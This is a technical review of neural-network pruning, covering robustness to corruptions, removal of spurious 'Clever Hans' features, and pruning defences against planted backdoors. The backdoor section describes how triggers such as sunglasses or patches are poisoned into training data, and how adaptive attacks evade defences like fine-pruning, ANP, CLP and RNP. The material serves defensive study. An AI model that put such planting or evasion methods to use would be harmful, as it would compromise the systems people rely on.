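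- **Weight rewinding** repeats the lottery-ticket procedure, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round and resetting the others to their values from early in training.
- **Learning-rate rewinding** does the same but keeps the trained weights. Only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, returns to its earlier value.
- **Edgepopup** and **biprop** never train the weights. They search for a good mask over random ones, and biprop also reduces each weight to one of two values.

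The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with about 95% of the weights removed. Of the methods listed, only fine-tuning simply prunes a finished model and then briefly retrains it. AugMix is a form of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. It mixes several random alterations but leaves out those used to create CIFAR-10-C. The edgepopup and biprop figures are for the versions that remove the same share of weights from every layer.

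| Method | Unaltered images, no augmentation | Corrupted images, no augmentation | Corrupted images, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 95.1% | 73.7% | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 68.0% | 85.4% |
| Gradual pruning | 93.9% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1% | 74.3% | 89.7% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.7% | 75.6% | 89.6% |
| Edgepopup | 94.0% | 73.1% | 87.8% |
| Biprop | 93.8% | 73.8% | 87.5% |

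Data augmentation helps far more than pruning here. AugMix adds 15.5 points to the unpruned network. Learning-rate rewinding adds 1.9 points without augmentation and only 0.4 with it. At 80% sparsity, Edgepopup beats the unpruned network by 3.0 points without augmentation but falls 1.4 points behind it with AugMix.

The extra training could explain much of what remains. Learning-rate rewinding needed 13 rounds to reach 95% sparsity, or about 2,080 epochs in total, compared with 160 for the unpruned network. Diffenderfer and colleagues report no unpruned network trained for as long. They did build up the method step by step from fine-tuning. A longer fine-tuning period gave 70.9% on corrupted images, rewinding the learning rate raised this to 72.6%, and spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. But every added round also brings another long training period,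 so this experiment does not separate the effect of gradual pruning from that of longer training. The comparison with the unpruned network is also imperfect because the rewinding methods used a slightly different version of ResNet-18.

Larger networks gained more. In a ResNet-18 twice the usual width, learning-rate rewinding with AugMix reached 90.8% accuracy on corrupted images, versus 89.3% for the unpruned network. Combining six such pruned networks, trained with two kinds of augmentation, reached 92.75%, a record at the time. Together, the six had about 30% as many weights as one unpruned network. The record shows that sparse networks can be useful in practice, but combining networks and augmenting the data also contributed to it.

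### Removing weights on which domains disagree

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, chose weights to improve performance in new domains. They reasoned that a weight useful for photographs, cartoons and sketches probably captures something general, while a weight that helps in one domain and hurts in another may capture a quirk of the data. The method doesn't require anyone to name a spurious feature.

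For each weight, they compute the gradient of the loss in every training domain and check whether its signs agree:

S = −(average of sign(g_m) · sign(g_n) over all pairs of training domains m and n)

If all three training domains would move the weight in the same direction, S is −1. If one disagrees, the three pairs give 1, −1 and −1, so S is 1/3. Like HYDRA, the method also trains an importance score for each weight, here called λ. The weight stays if

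λ − αS > 0

where α sets how much disagreement counts. With λ = 0.5 and α = 2, a weight on which all the domains agree gets 2.5 and stays. A weight on which one domain disagrees gets −0.17 and goes. In practice, S is a running average over many batches of images.

The trained weights never change and no fine-tuning follows, so this is pruning of a finished model. The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the domain left out of training. It includes magnitude pruning, also without fine-tuning, for comparison.

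| Weights removed | PACS, domain-aware | PACS, magnitude | OfficeHome, domain-aware | OfficeHome, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.7% | 84.4% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 40% | 87.8% | 84.3% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| 60% | 87.2% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 46.9% | 62.3% | 17.8% |

At 80% sparsity, the network remains usable after domain-aware pruning but not after magnitude pruning. On PACS, the domain-aware pruned network beats the unpruned one by 0.3 or 1.6 points, because Sazdar and colleagues give two figures for the unpruned baseline, 85.7% and 84.4%. On OfficeHome, accuracy falls by 5.4 points. They write that 80% sparsity retains over 98% of the original accuracy, but their average across five datasets falls from 65.7% to 62.2%, which is about 95% of the original.

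The PACS average also obscures differences between image types. At 80% sparsity, accuracy rises from 79.2% to 83.2% on sketches but falls from 97.9% to 92.4% on photographs.

Choosing the right sparsity is also difficult, because data from a new domain isn't available during development. When Sazdar and colleagues chose the sparsity using data from the training domains, the pruned network scored 87.0% on PACS but 64.2% on OfficeHome, 3.5 points below the unpruned network.

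Using disagreement between domains may not explain the gains at moderate sparsity. With α set to zero, the method does not use disagreement, yet its results were almost the same at low sparsity and clearly worse only at high sparsity. Some of the gain may come from the mask search itself, which runs for up to 100,000 steps on the training data.

Sazdar and colleagues also attacked the pruned networks with FGSM and PGD. The table gives accuracy on the unseen domain under PGD, with budgets on the 0–255 scale.

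| Budget | PACS, unpruned | PACS, 80% removed | OfficeHome, unpruned | OfficeHome, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 46.1% | 65.0% | 24.8% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The gains are large at small budgets but almost disappear at the usual budget of 8. Sazdar and colleagues ran PGD for only five or ten steps and report no results for AutoAttack or for attacks transferred from the unpruned network, so gradient masking could explain part of the gains. They also claim better robustness to natural corruptions but report no tests on corrupted images.

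### Why the studies disagree

Sparsity explains part of the disagreement. In the ResNet-18 experiments by Diffenderfer and colleagues, fine-tuning without augmentation lowered accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.1 points at 80% sparsity, but by 2.2 points at 90% and 5.7 at 95%. Task difficulty also matters. Gradual pruning to 90% lowered average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 0.8 points, while on ImageNet the drop was at least 4 points for every corruption in the detailed results. A network that distinguishes ten classes probably has more spare capacity than one that distinguishes a thousand.

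The pruning method explains less than Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest. Liebenwein and colleagues also retrained with the full schedule after every round, which is very close to learning-rate rewinding, and still found that pruning was harmful. Diffenderfer and colleagues note that the harm was greater in smaller networks, and argue that pruning helps only if the original network is large enough.

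Later evidence on model size is mixed. *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining* (2025) reports that larger vision transformers tolerate more pruning with little loss. But *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), which tests convolutional networks and vision transformers on 17 sets of distorted images, finds that smaller models are more stable under pruning.

The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. With AugMix and 95% sparsity, a ResNet-18 pruned with learning-rate rewinding scored higher than the unpruned network on average across the 15 corruptions. It scored higher on impulse noise (89.6% compared with 86.7%) but lower on Gaussian noise (79.2% compared with 81.7%). The pruned network is therefore more robust when judged by the average, but less robust if it has to match the original on every corruption.

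The data used to choose which weights to prune may matter as much as the pruning method. In the *Elastic ViTs* experiments, replacing ImageNet images with 1,000 samples drawn equally from the training sets of all the target tasks improved results by up to 5.3% at 60% sparsity, without retraining. This helps when engineers can collect examples of the conditions they expect, but it does not test robustness to unforeseen shifts.

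## Can explanations find and remove features a model should not rely on?

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined which pixels an image classifier's answers depended on. They found that the classifier, which scored well at recognising horses, relied on a copyright tag. The images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag in a corner. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers cut the tag out, and it changed its answer from car to horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

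Ordinary test data could not reveal the fault because the test photographs came from the same collection. The tag appeared on horses there too, so relying on it gave the right answer. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the image-recognition challenge overlooked the tag for many years. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its examiner's body language. They call the tag an artifact, a spurious feature that got into the data by accident.

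Explanations can uncover artifacts like this one, and several kinds of repair then make a model rely on them much less. But a repair can also remove useful information, and it can fail if the explanation is wrong or if other neurons carry the same signal.

### Dividing a score among neurons

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score for a class among the neurons that produced it. LRP starts at the output and works back to the pixels. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance is

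Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j.

Suppose three neurons contribute to a horse score, and a positive score means "horse". A photograph shows a horse pulling a cart and has a copyright tag in the corner.

| Neuron responds to | Activation | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse shape | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Copyright tag | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Wheels | 1 | −3 | −3 |

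The score is 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, and the relevances add up to the same total. LRP then divides the tag neuron's relevance of 6 among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two image patches contributed 2 and 1 to the neuron's activation of 3, they receive 4 and 2. Continuing down to the pixels produces a heatmap of the regions that supported or opposed the answer.

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar ones automatically. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two, one of portrait images and one of landscape images, it relied on the tag.

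### Pruning by relevance

*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) uses relevance as a pruning score. The method averages each neuron's or filter's relevance over a set of reference images, removes those with the lowest averages, and repeats, with or without fine-tuning between rounds. Its version of LRP counts only positive contributions, which total 8 in the example. The shape neuron gets 2/8 of the score (1.25), the tag neuron gets 6/8 (3.75), and the wheel neuron gets nothing, so it is removed first. The method matched or beat older pruning criteria when fine-tuning followed, and clearly beat them without it.

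Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, asked whether pruning should start with negative relevance or with relevance near zero. In the example, ranking by signed score prunes the wheel neuron first (score −3), while ranking by absolute value prunes the shape neuron first (absolute value 2). They treated this choice as a setting to tune, along with the propagation rules for different parts of the network. The settings that gave the best explanations were not always the best for pruning.

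All these versions would keep the tag neuron because it is the most relevant of the three. Relevance measures how much the network relies on a neuron, not whether it should rely on it. Repairing the classifier requires extra information about which features are legitimate.

### Projecting out a known artifact

Four kinds of repair get that information in different ways:

| Repair | What it requires | What it changes |
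|---|---|---|
| Projection | Examples with and without a known artifact | Resets activations to a normal value along the artifact's direction |
| Damping | Clean examples, even if nobody knows what the artifact is | Weakens neurons that the clean examples hardly use |
| Feature removal | Interpretable features and a person to judge them | Sets the rejected features to zero |
| Last-layer retraining | Labelled examples in which the artifact does not predict the class | Relearns how much each existing feature counts |

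The usual test is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. In the three-neuron example, that group is cars with a tag. Their activations of 0, 3 and 1 give a horse score of 3, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, represent an artifact as a direction in a layer's activations. They train a linear classifier to distinguish activations with the artifact from those without it. This gives a vector v of length 1 that points from one group towards the other. Each activation vector x then becomes

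h(x) = x − (v·x − v·z) v

where z is the average for images without the artifact. The formula moves x to the clean average along v and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. If only the tag neuron responds to the tag, v is (0, 1, 0). The tagged car's activations change from (0, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and its horse score falls from 3 to −3. The network needs no retraining.

Anders and colleagues tried this on a skin-lesion classifier with 82% test accuracy. In its training data, coloured plasters appeared only next to one kind of benign mole, so the classifier might mistake a cancer next to a plaster for a harmless mole. Adding the plaster direction to the activations in one layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30. Projection raised it back to 0.96.

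This recovery doesn't show that v represents plasters, because projection cancels any shift along v and would undo the damage even if v had nothing to do with them. Anders and colleagues therefore used heatmaps to check what v responded to. In the layer these figures come from, v responded partly to the moles, while a deeper layer gave a direction that matched the plasters much more precisely. The probabilities are also averages over training images, so they don't show how often the repaired classifier would recognise a cancer next to a real plaster.

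### Damping what clean examples never use

Projection only works on artifacts that someone has noticed. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, considered a user who downloads a finished model and has a small set of clean images. None of them contains the artifact, so every explanation looks right. Their method multiplies each neuron's activation by

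c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

where E[a²] is the neuron's average squared activation on the clean images and λ sets the strength of the damping. The formula balances two costs. Scaling a neuron by c changes the explanations of clean images, at a cost proportional to (1 − c)²E[a²]. It also leaves the network exposed to whatever else might activate that neuron, at a cost proportional to λc². This value of c makes the sum as small as possible.

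Suppose E[a²] is 4 for the shape neuron, 0 for the tag neuron and 1 for the wheel neuron. With λ = 0.25, the factors are 0.94, 0 and 0.8. The tagged car's horse score falls from 3 to −2.4, while an untagged horse with a shape activation of 2 still scores 1.88.

A neuron may respond to both an artifact and something useful, so Linhardt and colleagues also offer a version that damps combinations of neurons, using the main directions in which clean activations vary. In most experiments, they chose the strongest damping that lowered accuracy on clean validation data by no more than 5%.

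In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set, then trained a small language model to tell positive from negative reviews.

| Test reviews | Accuracy before damping | Accuracy after damping |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentence added to every review | 50.0% | 88.8% |

The original model's 50% accuracy suggests that it called almost every review with the sentence positive, so its accuracy on negative ones would be close to zero. If half the test reviews are negative, the repaired model must have classified at least 77.6% of them correctly, even if it made no mistakes on positive ones. Accuracy for the worst-served group therefore probably improved much more than average accuracy.

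The results on images were less consistent. When Linhardt and colleagues pasted a coloured patch onto skin-lesion images, damping raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points but did not remove the patch's effect. For a grey frame associated with mountain bikes, none of the repairs they tested improved on the original model.

They also fine-tuned the whole skin-lesion model on clean images. This improved accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on patched ones virtually unchanged. So a network may keep relying on an artifact even when its new training data lack it.

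### Removing features that a person rejects

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, have a person decide which features are irrelevant. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they use sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of more interpretable features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current input, vᵢ is its direction, and ε is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to capture. Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that affect a classifier's answer. A person examines these features and marks the ones unrelated to the task, and SHIFT sets their strengths to zero.

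Unlike projection, SHIFT leaves an input unchanged if the rejected features are inactive in it. It also doesn't require examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, because a person decides which features to reject. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT improved how well a classifier generalised.

The error term limits what this kind of editing can remove. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied the same feature-tracing method to a classifier trained on short biographies and found that some of the error terms also influenced the classifier's answers. Information about an unwanted feature could therefore remain in the network even after someone removes every feature that seems to represent it.

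### Retraining only the last layer

The main alternative to removing features is to keep them all and change their weights. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this for classifiers that have learned useful features alongside spurious ones. As *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the method, engineers first train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer by logistic regression on a small, group-balanced dataset.

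One standard test is Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. In balanced data, land birds appear as often in front of water as in front of land, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird, and the weight on the background should fall towards zero. In the three-neuron example, equal shares of cars and horses would have tags in the balanced data. Retraining might then change the weights from 1, 2 and −3 to 1, 0 and −3, which would lower the tagged car's horse score from 3 to −3.

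In 2022, this simple method achieved state-of-the-art results on popular tests of spurious correlations. It also made large ImageNet classifiers rely less on background and texture after minutes of training on one graphics processor. Retraining can strengthen useful features as well as weaken spurious ones, while damping can only weaken features.

But someone has to know about the artifact and collect labelled examples that break its link with the class. Linhardt and colleagues tested last-layer retraining without such examples, and it did worse than damping on some datasets. This comparison gives damping an advantage, because they designed it for cases where such examples are missing. They also warn that retraining on a small dataset can introduce new spurious features.

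The last layer may also be the wrong place to intervene. Linhardt and colleagues found that the artifacts in the skin-lesion and mountain-bike images were easiest to detect in layers near the input. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

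### Targeted correction in language models

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) extended relevance-based pruning to individual weights in the Llama and OPT language models. To correct an unwanted behaviour, such as writing toxic text, they calculate each weight's average relevance twice, once on general text and once on examples of the behaviour. They then remove the weights that matter mainly for the behaviour, which requires no fine-tuning. For example, they would remove a weight with a relevance of 0.9 on toxic text and 0.1 on general text, but keep a weight with 0.9 on both. Relevance on toxic text alone would not distinguish these two weights.

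Another option is to measure the effect of removal directly. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks a language model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) one at a time and records how much the loss on a task increases. It then uses these measurements to choose which individual weights to prune.

Such measurements can still mislead. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before answering. Pruning by the obvious score, a neuron's effect on the final answer, made reasoning accuracy collapse. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the damage. The experiments also failed to locate causal importance in groups of fewer than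 about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. This is a serious problem for removing an unwanted behaviour by deleting a handful of neurons.

### Losing useful information with the artifact

Repairs do the least damage when the artifact has its own neurons. Suppose instead that the tag's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps with horse shape. An untagged horse with activations (2, 0, 0) has a score of 2. If the clean average along v is 0.6, projection changes the activations to (1.64, −0.48, 0) and lowers the score to 0.68, a loss of about two-thirds even though the picture has no tag.

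Anders and colleagues ran into this problem with a classifier that told men from women in photographs and treated shirt collars as a sign of a man. The direction they found for collars also responded to uncovered ears, and projection shifted the predictions towards "female" more than intended. Projection corrected a larger percentage of the classifier's wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. But the classifier had been right 94% of the time, so projection spoiled more answers than it corrected, and accuracy fell.

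A repair may also remove cues that a model needs to classify some people correctly. Linhardt and colleagues damped a classifier for blond hair in the CelebA photographs. It then recognized more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, partly because shirt collars no longer counted as strongly against blond hair. But it recognized fewer of the blond people in hats or blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the classifier had probably relied on weaker clues.

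*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) addresses this problem by correcting only some inputs. For each image, the method checks a condition, such as whether the artifact was relevant to the prediction. If the condition holds, it reruns the later layers with the artifact's direction projected out. In the example, the untagged horse would keep its score of 2. A tagged horse could still lose useful information, and an artifact that the check misses would stay uncorrected.

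### When other neurons take over

A network may contain a backup that becomes active only after a repair. Suppose t is the strength of the tag, one neuron outputs h₁ = ReLU(t), and a neuron in the next layer outputs h₂ = ReLU(t − h₁). The horse score includes h₁ + h₂. When t = 3, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so h₂ has no relevance. Deleting the first neuron raises h₂ to 3, and the tag has the same influence as before.

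Recalculating relevance after every removal, as Yeom and colleagues do, would reveal the second neuron, which a single round of scoring would miss. The cancelling effects in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* show that single neurons can be poor guides to what a larger group does, but they are not direct evidence of backup neurons.

Fine-tuning can also restore a model's reliance on an artifact. If the training set still has tags only on pictures of horses, further training can teach the remaining neurons to detect the tags.

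### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation may miss an artifact that the model uses. Anders and colleagues coloured some of the handwritten digits in one class at a time and trained a network on each version. When they coloured 8s, the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but their automatic analysis of heatmaps did not reveal the artifact.

Explanations can also change when the model's answers do not. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons from a network. Its predictive performance hardly changed, but the explanations changed drastically. The pruned network might have reached its answers in a different way, but Tan concludes that most popular explanation methods are not reliable enough. *How to Probe* reports that explanations depend strongly on how the final classification layer was trained. A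 heatmap that looks better after last-layer retraining is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

A more direct check is to change the artifact and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. After a repair, a classifier should still recognise a horse without the tag and a car with it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses generated counterexamples for the repair itself.

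## Can pruning remove a hidden backdoor?

The copyright tag in the horse photographs became a shortcut by accident. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a similar shortcut made on purpose, by adding the same small trigger to some training images and labelling them as one class. The trained model then predicts that class whenever the trigger appears.

Pruning often weakens a hidden backdoor. In good cases, it removes the backdoor almost completely and lowers accuracy on clean inputs by one or two points. But results vary widely between attacks, and defenders usually can't check whether pruning worked because they don't know the trigger.

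### How a backdoor gets into a network

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced an attack on face recognition. They added a particular pair of sunglasses to the faces of 180 of the 1,283 people in a dataset and labelled all 180 as one target person. The trained network was 97.8% accurate on ordinary faces but identified every test face with the sunglasses as the target. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen answer, was 100%.

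Training lowers the average loss over all examples, including the poisoned ones, so the network learns the normal task and the backdoor together. Clean images never contain the trigger, so the network can use a few neurons only to detect the trigger.

A small network with three neurons shows how this works. Its inputs are two ordinary pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a corner pixel t, which is 0.1 in clean images and 1 when the trigger is present:

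h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(5t − 1)

The score is h₁ − h₂ + 10h₃, and a positive score means class A. A clean class B image with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8 scores −0.6, so it is classified correctly. Adding the trigger raises h₃ from 0 to 4 and the score to 39.4. Deleting h₃ brings the score back to −0.6 and changes nothing on clean images. This is the best case for pruning because the third neuron is both harmful and unnecessary.

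### Neurons that stay idle on clean data

The defence that Liu and colleagues proposed, fine-pruning, gives each neuron k its average activation on N clean images as a score:

sₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ aₖ(xᵢ)

The method removes the lowest-scoring neurons from the last convolutional layer until accuracy on a clean validation set falls by a chosen amount, then fine-tunes the network on clean data. In the example, it removes h₃ first because h₃ has a score of zero.

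In practice, pruning first removes neurons that are idle on all inputs, which has no effect. It then removes the backdoor neurons, followed by neurons that the normal task needs. In Liu and colleagues' three tests, attack success dropped sharply only after they had removed 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure this drop, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy starts to fall.

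Fine-tuning alone may leave the backdoor intact. Because h₃ is zero on every clean image, its weights have zero gradient, and training on clean images never changes them. The table gives attack success, with clean accuracy in parentheses. The speech trigger was a noise pattern, and the traffic-sign trigger was a sticky note. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes that attack harder to defend against.

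| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |

The results for spoken digits and traffic signs are the strongest evidence for pruning before fine-tuning. The face result is weaker evidence because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor.

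### Neurons that cause errors when disturbed

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons by slightly changing the network's weights. They found that these changes made backdoored networks fail more easily than normal ones. The backdoored networks assigned many of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, even though the images had no trigger.

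The three-neuron network behaves the same way. Suppose each neuron's weight and constant can change by up to 40%. For the clean class B image, the input to h₃ can then rise from −0.5 to 0.1, which adds 1.0 to the score and makes the answer wrong. The same changes to h₁ and h₂, even together, leave the answer correct.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to learn a mask value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. It minimises

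α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w and b are the network's weights and constants, and L is the loss on clean images. The maximum is over all changes δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term keeps clean accuracy high, and the second favours masks that make the network resistant to these changes. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, removed neurons with mask values below 0.2, and did not fine-tune the network.

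A longer search for harmful disturbances can make the defence worse. The Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, succeeded 0.5% of the time when the defence used one search step and 31.3% of the time when it used ten. Wu and Wang explain that, with this limit on disturbance size, a longer search makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the method can no longer pick out the ones that carry the backdoor.

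### Channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds

A channel that detects a small trigger has to react strongly to a small change in the image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore score each channel by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

‖wₖ‖ · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_{l−1}‖₂

where ‖wₖ‖ is the norm of the channel's own weights and the other factors are the spectral norms of the earlier layers. This is the norm product that can greatly overstate a network's sensitivity. The looseness matters less here because the method only compares channels within a layer, which all share the factors from earlier layers. Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) can therefore use the norm of each channel's own weights and remove a channel if

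‖wₖ‖ > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. Suppose 63 channels have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 5. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so with u = 3 the cut-off is 2.55 and only the last channel goes.

The method needs no images and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor, but someone has to choose u. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, and found that about 9 worked best for one VGG-16 network. They recommend values between 3 and 4 for most networks.

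### Neurons exposed by unlearning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first make the network forget its normal task. Their method, RNP, has three steps:

1. Change the weights θ to maximise the loss on clean images, and stop when accuracy is no better than guessing. Call the resulting weights θ̂.
2. Freeze θ̂ and learn a mask value between 0 and 1 for each filter, to minimise L(m ⊙ θ̂) on the same images.
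3. Go back to the original network and remove the filters with the lowest mask values.

The first step mostly damages the neurons that process clean images and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact. The damaged network tends to classify every clean image as the attacker's class, so lowering the mask values of backdoor filters in the second step can reduce the loss. Li and colleagues instead explain the effect as the network reusing backdoor neurons to replace the clean features it has lost.

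Both explanations require the backdoor neurons to be at least slightly active on clean images. In the three-neuron network, h₃ stays at exactly zero, so its mask value has no gradient and remains 1. RNP would miss this neuron, but fine-pruning would remove it first.

### Comparing the published results

The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, as reported by the researchers who proposed each method.

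| Method | Clean images needed | Attacks tested | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP (Wu and Wang) | 500 | 6 | 97.6% → 1.2% | 94.0% → 92.5% |
| CLP (Zheng and colleagues) | None | 7 | 98.7% → 2.8% | 94.0% → 93.4% |
| RNP (Li and colleagues) | 500 | 12 | 96.3% → 5.0% | 93.5% → about 92% |

These averages don't show which method is best, because each comes from a different set of attacks. In the RNP tests, ANP left an average attack success rate of 14.3% instead of 1.2%. Much of that average came from one attack that makes the backdoor's features overlap with normal ones. That attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time after ANP, compared with 1.8% after RNP.

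Results for fine-pruning, the older baseline, also vary between papers. After fine-pruning, an attack using faint wavy stripes as its trigger still succeeded 0.3% of the time in Wu and Wang's tests and 19.2% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests, although both used the same kind of network and 500 clean images. A new method can therefore look much better or worse depending on how its developers set up the comparison.

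### Attackers who expect pruning

The main objection to pruning is that an attacker who expects it can make the backdoor share neurons with normal behaviour. Deleting the backdoor then also damages the model's performance on its normal task.

Liu and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. Against an earlier attack on spoken digits, pruning alone had reduced attack success to 13%, with a loss of about four points of clean accuracy. Against the new attack, the same protection lowered clean accuracy by 55 points. Fine-pruning, which adds fine-tuning after pruning, still reduced attack success to 0% on faces and spoken digits and to 36.6% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning can change the weights of the neurons that the backdoor shares with normal behavior because clean inputs activate them.

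Li and colleagues also designed two attacks to evade their own defence, RNP. The harder one succeeded 73.4% of the time with no defence, 54.0% after ANP and 18.1% after RNP. They don't claim that RNP will withstand future attacks, and they report that it has trouble when the attacker has poisoned 1% or less of the training data.

### Independent benchmarks

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compares 16 defences against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. These cover three datasets, four network designs, and 2 to 100 clean images per class. No newer pruning method beat fine-pruning's median results overall. ANP and CLP were comparable to fine-pruning. RNP did consistently worse than ANP, although RNP ranked above ANP in its own paper.

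Two newer fine-tuning methods removed backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning, though they lowered accuracy on clean images more. Pruning's one advantage was that its results depended less on the number of clean images available, because fine-tuning can overfit when it has only a few.

Results varied widely for most methods, so a low median could hide many failures. Many defended networks also failed to recover the correct answer even when the attack no longer worked. For example, a network might classify a triggered picture of a cat as "dog" instead of the attacker's class, "aeroplane".

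*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting. The amount of poisoned data affected defences in different ways. CLP became less effective as the share of poisoned images rose from 0.1% to 10%, perhaps because more neurons took part in the backdoor. With fine-pruning, the remaining attack success first rose and then fell sharply as that share increased. ANP did relatively well at every poisoning level, except against a few attacks. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller images, so success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a defence will work on larger tasks.

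*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, October 2026) re-examined this benchmark by applying each defence to a backdoored network and to a nearly identical one that was trained with at most ten poisoned images and had no working backdoor. The second network shows how much the defence lowers clean accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove.

In these tests, the effectiveness of fine-pruning depended heavily on the attack. Fine-pruning reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 runs with BadNets, a simple attack that uses a small visible patch. Against four other attacks, fine-pruning and two fine-tuning methods succeeded in only one of 69 runs in total.

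Xu and colleagues also found that the benchmark chooses ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on test images, information a real defender doesn't have. When they replaced this with a rule a defender could use, ANP's loss of clean accuracy on the BadNets comparison network rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

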